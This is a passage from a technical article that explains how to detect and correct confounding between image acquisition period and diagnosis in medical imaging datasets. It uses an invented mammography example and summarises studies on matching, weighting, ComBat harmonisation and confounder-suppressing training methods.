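The X-ray tube's voltage also remained uneven, exceeding 80 kilovolts in 8 controls but only 2 patients. This difference alone gives a calculated AUC of 0.57. The team had kept the scan dates but did not match on them. Karimov and colleagues did not train a model on unmatched scans for comparison or test theirs at another hospital, so the study shows the downside of matching more clearly than its benefit.

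### Differences that survive matching

Matching balances only the variables the team has recorded and chosen to match on. Suppose the hypothetical hospital upgraded its mammography software on 1 July 2021, and all its normal images from that year date from January to June. Matching by calendar year would pair them with cancers from the whole year, so half of the 2021 cancers but none of their matched normals would carry traces of the new software. Narrowing the window to 30 days would exclude most of these mismatched pairs. Matching on software version would exclude all of them, provided the file header records the version correctly.

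Calibration can follow a shorter cycle. If technicians calibrate the detector every Monday and the clinic for suspicious findings is held on Fridays, the cancers come from the end of the cycle and the routine exams from all parts of it. Even matching by week would not remove that difference. The header may not record such a fault at all, as with the misaligned collimator in Gdansk.

Requiring follow-up can bring back a difference in dates between the classes, since normal cases take longer to confirm than cancers. The breast cancer risk study, for example, accepted only controls who had remained free of disease for at least two years after the mammogram. A common end date for both classes solves this, but women who return for follow-up may still differ from those who move away or stop attending. In Istanbul, the controls were children whose doctors had suspected some other abnormality, so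 the reason for the scan still differed between the groups.

Matching by date also can't correct for changes in the disease itself, such as larger tumours in the earlier years. In the matched version of the invented dataset, 80% of the cancers still come from the old machine, so a good average result could hide a poor one on the new machine.

Schmitt and colleagues, who found traces of the laboratory and scanner in melanoma slides, recommend balancing all known variables of this kind between the classes. They consider it unfeasible to balance every possible variable, and point out that even randomised trials can balance only a few.

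Balancing one variable can also make a model encode another more strongly. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, balancing the countries made it harder to identify the country from the cancer model's internal features, but the AUC for identifying the scanner from them rose from 0.669 to 0.723. When the team also removed the diagnostic exams, the scanner AUC fell to 0.680 and the country AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.726. These are modest changes in single models, but they are a good reason to repeat the whole audit after each correction.

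### Restricting the dataset to shared years

If the team can't obtain older normal images, it can drop the years that have only one class. In the invented dataset, this leaves 2021 and 2022, with 2,000 normal images and 40 of the 200 cancers. Dropping those years removes the difference between the periods without assuming anything about how the old machine altered its images.

The loss affects testing as well as training. If a model finds 75% of the cancers in a test set, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points with 200 cancers and ±13 with 40.

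Restriction also works only if the two classes are spread similarly over the remaining time. In the thermal breast images of *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, the year still predicted the diagnosis within the two years that had images of both classes.

The team could cut fewer images, keeping the 120 cancers from 2017 on, if service records show that the hospital has used the same machine, software and settings since the start of that year. The normal images would still all date from 2021 and 2022, so this relies on the machine having stayed the same in ways the records may not cover.

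### Sampling equally within each period

When both classes occur in every period, the team can sample them so that the ratio of cancers to normal images is the same throughout. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 normal images turn out to be old:

| Year of the mammogram | Normal | Cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2013–2020 | 40 | 160 |
| 2021–2022 | 1,960 | 40 |

Taking 40 images from each of the four groups removes the link but leaves only 80 cancers and 80 normal images. The team could instead keep all 200 cancers, with four old images for every recent one, but then it could use only 50 normal images, 40 old and 10 recent. The two versions are equally precise for comparing averages, because 1/80 + 1/80 and 1/200 + 1/50 are both 0.025. Using only the recent images gives 0.0255, so with just 40 old normals, neither version is much more precise than that.

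Over-sampling keeps every image, but the team has to apply it to the combinations of class and period. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows in a worked example that over-sampling by class alone leaves the proportions within each class unchanged. To make the four groups equal here, the team would have to show the network each old normal image 49 times as often as each recent one, and the network might memorise those 40 images.

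In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested over-sampling by class and confounder together. In one experiment, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the confounder was the patient's sex. In the other, it had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in cross-sectional eye scans, and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated a difference in image acquisition. In both training sets, the confounder correctly predicted the diagnosis for 95% of the images (phi = 0.9).

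| Link between confounder and disease in the test | Chest X-rays, ordinary training | Chest X-rays, over-sampling | Eye scans, ordinary training | Eye scans, over-sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Reversed | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Over-sampling helped most when the confounder pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The results for eye scans varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.09 in the last row. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the gains may differ at another hospital.

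The confounder also remained visible in the features that the network used for diagnosis. A simple classifier could determine the patient's sex from them with 85% accuracy before over-sampling and 67% after. For the filter, accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%.

How much these methods help depends on how strong the link is. In a third experiment, which used handwritten digits with line thickness as the confounder, Müller and Berens found little benefit from any of their methods until the link exceeded 85%. At 98%, over-sampling was among the methods that raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30 on the reversed test.

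Dadrast and Usefi's breast MRI networks did far better on a collection they had not been trained on when both classes included images from both training sources. The experiment balanced the images' source rather than their date, but the same principle applies to dates.

A balanced sample is a poor guide to how a test will perform in practice. If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 89% of its positive results are correct when half the women tested have cancer, but only 7% are correct when one in a hundred does. Measures of overall accuracy can also change with the class balance. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) compared two samples of bowel tissue images from the same outside hospital. One measure of accuracy was 0.18 on a sample with equal numbers from nine classes and 0.32 on the remaining images,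 and one of the study's conclusions reversed at the natural class frequencies.

### Weighting the images

Instead of changing how often the network sees an image, the team can change how much an error on it counts. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a weight that, with period as the confounder, is

w = P(class) × P(period) / P(class, period)

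The top of the fraction is the share of the dataset that a group would have if class and period were unrelated. The bottom is the share it actually has. With 40 old normal images, a recent cancer gets the weight

w = (200/2,200) × (2,000/2,200) / (40/2,200) = 4.55

and an old cancer gets 0.11. The weights for old and recent normal images are 4.55 and 0.93. After weighting, cancers make up one eleventh of the total in both periods, so the date is useless for predicting cancer.

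The price is that most of the result now depends on a few images. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted images that would carry the same information:

n<sub>effective</sub> = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the cancers, the effective number is 200² / (160 × 0.11² + 40 × 4.55²), or about 48. The team has kept all 200 cancers, but that is only eight more than the 40 that restriction would have left. The formula applies to averages, so it may understate what a network can learn about tumours from the old images. More old normal images would raise the effective number, as the next table shows with the total number of normal images held at 2,000.

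| Old images among the 2,000 normals | Weight of an old normal | Weight of an old cancer | Weight of a recent cancer | Effective number of cancers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 146.36 | 0.09 | 4.63 | 46 |
| 40 | 4.55 | 0.11 | 4.55 | 48 |
| 400 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 3.73 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 2.36 | 137 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 |

In the first row, a single mammogram counts as much as 146 average ones, so anything unusual in it would affect what the network learns about normal breasts on the old machine. If there are no normal mammograms from the old machine, P(class, period) is zero for that group and the formula for the weight divides by zero. Makar and colleagues therefore assume that every combination occurs.

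Software may not report this as an error. It calculates weights only for images that exist, and in the original invented dataset it would give the old cancers a weight of 0.09 and the recent ones 4.64, which both look sensible. But every old image would still show cancer, so the network could still lower its error by treating the look of the old machine as a sign of cancer. Setting the weight of the old cancers to zero would prevent this, and is equivalent to restriction.

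Makar and colleagues tested weighting on chest X-rays in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. On test images without this link, the AUC was 0.62 with ordinary training and 0.69 with weighting. This difference is weak evidence because it is about as large as its standard error over the five runs. Weighting also raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 on test images that did have the link, where using sex as a shortcut should have helped the ordinary network, so that network may have trained badly.

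*Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which weighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. Its researchers attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines. *Contextures* also warns that weighted training overfits easily unless the network is strongly regularized or training is stopped early.

Discarding images may work better than weighting them for large networks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose mix of sources changes, cites experiments in which removing images from the majority group reduced errors on the minority, but raising the minority's weight did not. One likely reason is that a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly. Once the error on an image is close to zero, multiplying it by a weight of 4.55 changes very little.

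### The cost in rare cases

Restriction, strict matching and equal sampling can all discard cancer images that took years to collect. A critic could reasonably say that losing them does more harm than the confound. A training set with 40 cancers may lack some kinds of tumour. If a network trained on it finds 55% of the cancers in new patients, while the confounded network finds 60%, the hospital is better off with the confounded one, at least on the new machine.

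The American and British mammography study is the best evidence against this objection, because leaving out the diagnostic exams, which included most of the US cancers, did no visible harm to US screening results. However, the training set still contained 850 US and 4,424 UK cancers, so the finding may not apply to a dataset cut from 200 cancers to 40. The team lists corrections that keep such cases as a goal for future work.

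The critic's comparison also has to test both networks on the same recent images, because a random split would favour the confounded network. With only 40 recent cancers, a difference of five percentage points is two women, which is too few to show which network is better.

Fetching older normal images takes clerical work, but it spares a team from choosing between discarding its early cancer images and leaving them confounded with acquisition time. The team faces that choice when no older normal images exist, as with a new disease, or when the hospital has deleted them. It can then keep the early cancer images out of training until it has a way to use them safely, and look for a second hospital that has both classes from the same years.

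## Image correction and training methods that suppress the acquisition cue

A team that can't get normal mammograms from the old machine may still want to train on its 160 early cancers. The team can process the images to remove the old machine's look, or change the training so that the network does not use it. Most of these methods still need some images of both classes from each period, and several work best with balanced sampling.

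### Removing known artefacts

If the team knows what an artefact looks like, it can remove the artefact with a fixed rule, such as cropping off a strip, blacking out the letters at the edge or converting every file to the same format. This requires no labels, but the rule has to apply to every image, as it did in Gdansk.

Correction rules remove only the differences that someone has noticed. After Bender and colleagues corrected several known differences between two photoacoustic devices, a network could still tell the devices apart. Müller and Berens also cite a warning from DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study that a model may have several redundant shortcuts and switch to another when one is removed.

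A more ambitious approach trains a network to redraw images from one machine in the style of another, but this can change the diagnosis. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), researchers trained such networks on brain MRI scans and varied how many of the target images, whose style the network had to match, contained tumours. They translated 300 new images, 53% of them with tumours. With CycleGAN, a popular method, a classifier diagnosed tumours in more of the translated images when more of the target images contained them. CycleGAN rewards the network for making its output resemble the target collection as a whole, including how often tumours occur.

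In the invented dataset, cancer appears in all of the old machine's images and 2% of the new machine's. A network that redraws old images in the new style could therefore learn to erase tumours.

### Harmonising measurements with ComBat

*Harmonisation* is processing that makes images from different machines or periods look or measure alike. The best-known statistical method, ComBat, comes from genetics. It usually works on measurements taken from images, such as texture or the thickness of the brain's cortex, and needs to know which batch (machine, hospital or period) each image came from. Bridgeford and colleagues write its model of a measurement *y* from batch *i* as

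y = f(x) + γ<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>ε

where *f(x)* is the value expected from known properties of the patient, such as age, γ<sub>i</sub> is a constant that the batch adds, δ<sub>i</sub> is a factor by which it stretches the remaining variation, and ε is that variation. ComBat estimates these terms and then reverses the batch's effect:

corrected y = (y − f(x) − γ<sub>i</sub>) / δ<sub>i</sub> + f(x)

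It also pools information across many measurements, which makes the estimates for small batches steadier.

Batch correction can remove part of the difference between sick and healthy patients when the batches contain different shares of sick patients. In the earlier example, brightness averages 130 for the early cancers, 120 for the recent cancers and 100 for the recent normal images. The simplest correction subtracts each period's average, which is 130 for the early period and 100.4 for the recent one. The early cancers then average 0, the recent cancers 19.6 and the recent normal images −0.4. Among recent images, cancers are still 20 brighter than normal images. But over the whole dataset the gap is only 4.3, because subtracting the early average removed the brightness due to cancer along with the machine's effect.

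The team can prevent this by including the diagnosis in *f(x)*. The software then subtracts only 10, the amount by which early cancers are brighter than recent ones, and the gap is 20 throughout. As before, this assumes that the old machine brightened normal breasts by the same amount.

It also makes the result look more certain than it is, as Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed for genetic data in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*. Only batches with both classes provide information about the difference between them. With *c<sub>i</sub>* cancers and *n<sub>i</sub>* normal images in batch *i*, the effective sample size is

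ν = Σ<sub>i</sub> 1 / (1/c<sub>i</sub> + 1/n<sub>i</sub>)

The early period contributes nothing to this sum, and the recent period contributes 39.2. Someone who receives the corrected data and ignores the periods would calculate 1/(1/200 + 1/2,000), or 181.8, and would think they had 4.6 times as much information as they do.

Nygaard and colleagues replaced the data in the ComBat software's own example with random numbers, and the standard test still found too many differences between the groups. Larger samples did not help if the imbalance stayed the same. They also reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After ComBat, 2,011 genes appeared to differ, compared with 11 when they left the data uncorrected and accounted for batch in the statistical test. In a less unbalanced experiment, the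 numbers were 1,003 and 377.

### ComBat on brain scans

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested both versions of ComBat on images. The first test used 100 patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 healthy people from one site, and 10 patients and 100 healthy people from another. In the second, they predicted sex from brain scans, with 95% of the women at one site and 95% of the men at the other. They also ran both tests with equal numbers of each class at each site. The AUCs were as follows.

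| Task | Link between site and class | No harmonisation | ComBat without the class | ComBat with the class | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dementia or impairment | Strong | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or impairment | None | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sex | Strong | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sex | None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When acquisition and class were strongly linked, ComBat removed much of the signal unless class was included as a covariate. Including it required the true class of every test case, which a hospital doesn't have for a new patient awaiting diagnosis. When there was no link, harmonisation made no difference.

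PrettYharmonize corrects each new case once as if the patient were sick and once as if healthy. A model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the predictions. Its developers tested it on simulated data that contained only site effects, where accuracy should be close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy was 75% to 83% without the method and 52% to 59% with it. Its AUC of 0.84 for dementia may still partly reflect site effects, because the test cases had the same link between site and diagnosis as the training cases.

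ComBat can also go wrong when the batches differ in age. If one batch is mostly young people and the other mostly old, ComBat has to extrapolate from each to the other. In simulations by Bridgeford and colleagues, this worked if the measurement changed linearly with age. If the relation was nonlinear and the ages barely overlapped, the batches could differ as much after correction as before. The researchers therefore match people before estimating the correction, as they did when comparing collections of brain scans. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) likewise recommends ComBat for fairly large groups that are balanced in age and sex and overlap substantially in age.

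Even a successful correction may not improve diagnosis. *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses which acquisition setting to correct for, if any. On CT scans of lung cancer, correcting for the reconstruction filter alone lowered a measure of batch differences from 0.276 to 0.032. But on both CT and MRI, the AUC after the program's correction did not differ significantly from the AUC with no correction or with any other harmonisation method tested. The researchers did not create a link between diagnosis and machine, so there may have been no shortcut to remove.

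*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) did create such a link, between hospital and diagnosis, and applied ComBat to the features of six large pretrained pathology networks. ComBat gave no consistent benefit, possibly because it adjusts the average and spread of each feature separately, while a classifier can recognise the hospital from combinations of features. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses the more thorough iterative null-space projection, which trains a simple classifier to predict the site, removes the combination of features it used, and repeats. If site and diagnosis are linked, though, removing that combination may also remove signs of disease.

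### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to stop a network from encoding the acquisition period in the first place. It needs a period label for every training image. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of features. Two small classifiers use this list, one to predict the disease and the other the period. The encoder's training minimises

error on the disease − λ × error on the period

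so it improves when the disease becomes easier to predict and the period harder. The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. Meanwhile, the period classifier keeps trying to reduce its own error. In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* does this in a single pass by flipping the sign of the period classifier's corrections before they reach the encoder.

The two goals conflict if disease and period are linked. Suppose a share *p* of the patients in a period are sick. A model flags a share p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate of that period's images. If the features contain no trace of the period, the model has to flag the same share in both periods. For a model that works equally well in both, this means

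(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = 0

If the acquisition periods have different shares of sick patients, the model has to flag healthy people as often as sick ones, which makes it useless.

In the invented dataset, a model that retains no information about the acquisition period and finds 75% of the early cancers must also flag 75% of the recent images. Even if it finds all 40 recent cancers, it raises a false alarm on at least 74.5% of the recent normal images. In a real network, the compromise between classification accuracy and removing period information will depend on λ. Over-sampling until both periods have the same share of cancers removes the conflict, but this requires some early normal images.

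*A Confounding Factors-Inhibition Adversarial Learning Framework for Multi-site fMRI Mental Disorder Identification* (2025) alternates between training on the disease and on the site, and reports better results than existing methods. A high score alone does not show that the site information is gone. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that researchers often claim to have removed site information without measuring whether any remains. The test of a model's internal features described earlier can check this. Adversarial training also scales poorly beyond one confounder, according to *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025), which is a drawback if machine, software and exam type all changed over the years.

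### Splitting features into disease and confounder parts

Instead of discarding the confounder, a network can store it separately. The encoder's features are divided into two parts, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>. One classifier predicts the disease from *z*<sub>1</sub> and another predicts the confounder from *z*<sub>2</sub>. Training minimises

average error of the two classifiers + λ × D(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>)

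where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. At diagnosis, the model uses only *z*<sub>1</sub>. Like adversarial training, this needs a confounder label for every training image.

Müller and Berens compared adversarial training, over-sampling and three choices of *D*. *Distance correlation* measures whether images that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. *Mutual information* measures how much one part reveals about the other, and estimating it requires an additional network. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures the difference between two distributions.

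In the experiments, which were described earlier, the confounder (line thickness for the digits, sex for the chest X-rays and an artificial filter for the eye scans) predicted the correct class for 95% of the training images. The AUCs below are for test images in which the link between confounder and class was reversed. The next two columns show how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the confounder from the features used for diagnosis, where 50% is ideal.

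| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, eye scans | Sex recognised | Filter recognised | Training time, chest X-rays | Training time, eye scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% | 6 min | 5 min |
| Over-sampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% | 2 min | 6 min |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 76% | 19 min | 11 min |
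| Adversarial + over-sampling | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 65% | 8 min | 12 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% | 14 min | 11 min |
| Distance correlation + over-sampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% | 3 min | 10 min |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 53% | 52 min | 76 min |
| Mutual information + over-sampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 54% | 23 min | 63 min |
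| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 88% | 5 min | 9 min |
| MMD + over-sampling | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 96% | 1 min | 7 min |

Distance correlation with over-sampling did best overall and added little training time. On the chest X-rays, however, over-sampling alone was practically as good. The gain was larger on the eye scans, where the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.98 and varied much less between training runs. Without over-sampling, distance correlation barely helped on the chest X-rays, as expected from the conflict described above. Mutual information did well even without over-sampling, so the conflict doesn't always make a method ineffective in practice. But training with mutual information took over eight hours on the digits, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

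Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the link up to 98%. On the eye scans, the methods began to help at about 90% and raised the AUC by as much as 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. Adversarial training was competitive at 95% but not at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

Even at 98%, every combination of class and confounder still occurred in training, so these results don't show what would happen in a dataset without overlap. The networks also had only four features, two for each part, and had to handle only one known confounder.

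### SpurCon

Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to images that belong together and different features to images that don't. It can suppress a confounder by treating images that share a diagnosis but were taken under different conditions as belonging together. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SpurCon*, which can also estimate missing confounder labels.

An expert first marks 20 images for each value of the confounder, such as 20 with a ruler and 20 without, half of them from each diagnosis. A frozen pretrained network turns the images into features. The average features of each set of 20 serve as its prototype, and every other image gets the label of the prototype it most resembles. The AUC of these estimated labels was 0.97 for medical devices in chest X-rays but only 0.81 for rulers in skin photographs.

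The team then trains a small additional network on the features. For each image *i*, the error is

− Σ<sub>k</sub> (α<sub>k</sub> / |P<sub>k</sub>|) Σ<sub>p in P<sub>k</sub></sub> log [ exp(s<sub>ip</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>a</sub> exp(s<sub>ia</sub>/τ) ]

Here *s* is the similarity of two images' features, τ is a scaling constant, and the sum over *a* covers all other images in the batch. The sets *P<sub>k</sub>* contain images with the same diagnosis as *i*. Their weights α<sub>k</sub> are 4 for images of the same patient with a different confounder value, 2 for images of the same patient with the same value, and 1 for images of other patients. Finally, a simple classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from the new features, with more weight on rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder.

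The first test was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, with medical devices as the confounder. About 96% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a device, compared with 1% of those without a finding. The second test was to detect skin cancer, with rulers as the confounder. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of diagnosis and confounder where it is lowest.

| Method | Chest X-rays, worst group | Chest X-rays, AUC | Skin, worst group | Skin, AUC |
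|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple classifier on the pretrained features | 35.6% | 0.690 | 0.0% | 0.863 |
| Same, with rare combinations weighted more | 71.0% | 0.888 | 58.6% | 0.835 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 0.889 | 65.0% | 0.848 |

Weighting the rare combinations produced most of the improvement, although it used labels from SpurCon's first step. The contrastive training added two percentage points on the chest X-rays and six on the skin photographs, where the smallest test group has only 27 images.

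The skin result probably has more to do with class imbalance than with rulers. Fewer than 2% of the training images were malignant. Rulers appeared in 24% of the malignant images and 13% of the benign ones, a weak association. The first classifier missed every cancer in at least one group, yet had the highest AUC of the three. A lower decision threshold might have caught many of the missed cancers.

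Wrong labels reduce SpurCon's benefit. When Nadir and colleagues changed 20% of the estimated labels for the skin photographs, worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that of the weighted classifier. But SpurCon took only about eight minutes to train on the skin photographs, while three earlier methods took between 46 and 75 minutes.

To suppress the cue from acquisition period, the most useful pairs would be two normal mammograms of the same woman, one from each machine. The invented dataset has no such pairs. SpurCon could group the early cancers with the recent ones, but the network would not learn to group normal mammograms from the old machine with the other normal mammograms.

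### Training only the last layer on biased data

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) took a simpler approach in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, first training a whole network to detect pneumonia on data in which pneumonia had no link to the confounder. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to detect heart failure on confounded data. The frozen layers should represent lungs and fluid rather than the confounder, so the last layer should have little information about the confounder to use. The method needs diagnosis labels for both diseases but no confounder labels for the heart failure images. Researchers still have to make sure that the pneumonia data are unbiased.

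In one experiment, age and heart failure were completely confounded in the training data, where all patients with heart failure were 63 or older and all the others were younger. On 111 test patients without this link, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.66 (95% CI 0.54–0.77) and the two-stage method reached 0.84 (95% CI 0.73–0.92), though both intervals are wide. Networks whose frozen layers were trained on two large public X-ray collections, without the additional pneumonia training, did less well.

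Another experiment imitated a difference in image processing by blurring the X-rays of sick and healthy patients by different amounts. The two-stage method again did better than ordinary training. A further experiment gradually introduced the same link between blur and disease into the pneumonia data. The method still worked when the link was weak, but as the link approached 100%, the method did little better than ordinary training unless the blurring was hard to recognise.

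Jabbour and colleagues note that the method depends on the two diseases sharing visual features. It also depends on the frozen features containing little information about the machine or hospital, which is often not the case. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large pretrained networks and found that their features predicted a slide's hospital more accurately than its cancer type. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* shows that even an untrained network's features can reveal where a brain scan was made. A last layer trained on the invented dataset could use such features as easily as it uses signs of cancer.

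### As overlap shrinks to nothing

The next table considers what happens to each method as early normal images become scarce, and then when there are none.

| Method | Few early normal images | No early normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a known artefact | Works as usual | Still removes that artefact, but the dataset can't show whether the old machine left other traces on normal images |
| ComBat without the diagnosis | Removes part of the disease signal | Treats the early cancers' typical appearance as a machine effect |
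| ComBat with the diagnosis | Relies on a few images and overstates certainty | Has to assume that the machine alters both classes alike |
| Adversarial training and feature splitting | Need over-sampling, which repeats the same few images | Over-sampling is impossible, and removing the period also removes signs of disease |
| SpurCon | A few pairs have a large influence | Has no normal pairs from different machines |
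| Training only the last layer | Can work with unbiased features | Can still work with unbiased features |

If the 40 recent cancers were missing too, ComBat with diagnosis as a covariate would have no unique solution. Nieto and colleagues therefore had to keep a few cases of the rarer class at each site in their experiments.

The last-layer method can work even when there is no overlap, because its features come from other data. For mammograms, a team could first train a network to detect calcifications on a collection in which they are equally common on both machines. The team would then have to check that the features contain little information about the machine.

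Another way to bring in outside information is to image the same object or person on both machines. Any difference between the images is due to the machines, so the team can estimate a correction without using the diagnosis. Nieto and colleagues mention phantoms, test objects that imitate tissue, and volunteers scanned on each machine. Volunteers are an option for MRI, but a phantom is preferable for mammography because it avoids exposing healthy women to X-rays. Both methods require the old machine to still be running, and a phantom image made today may not match how that machine worked in 2013.
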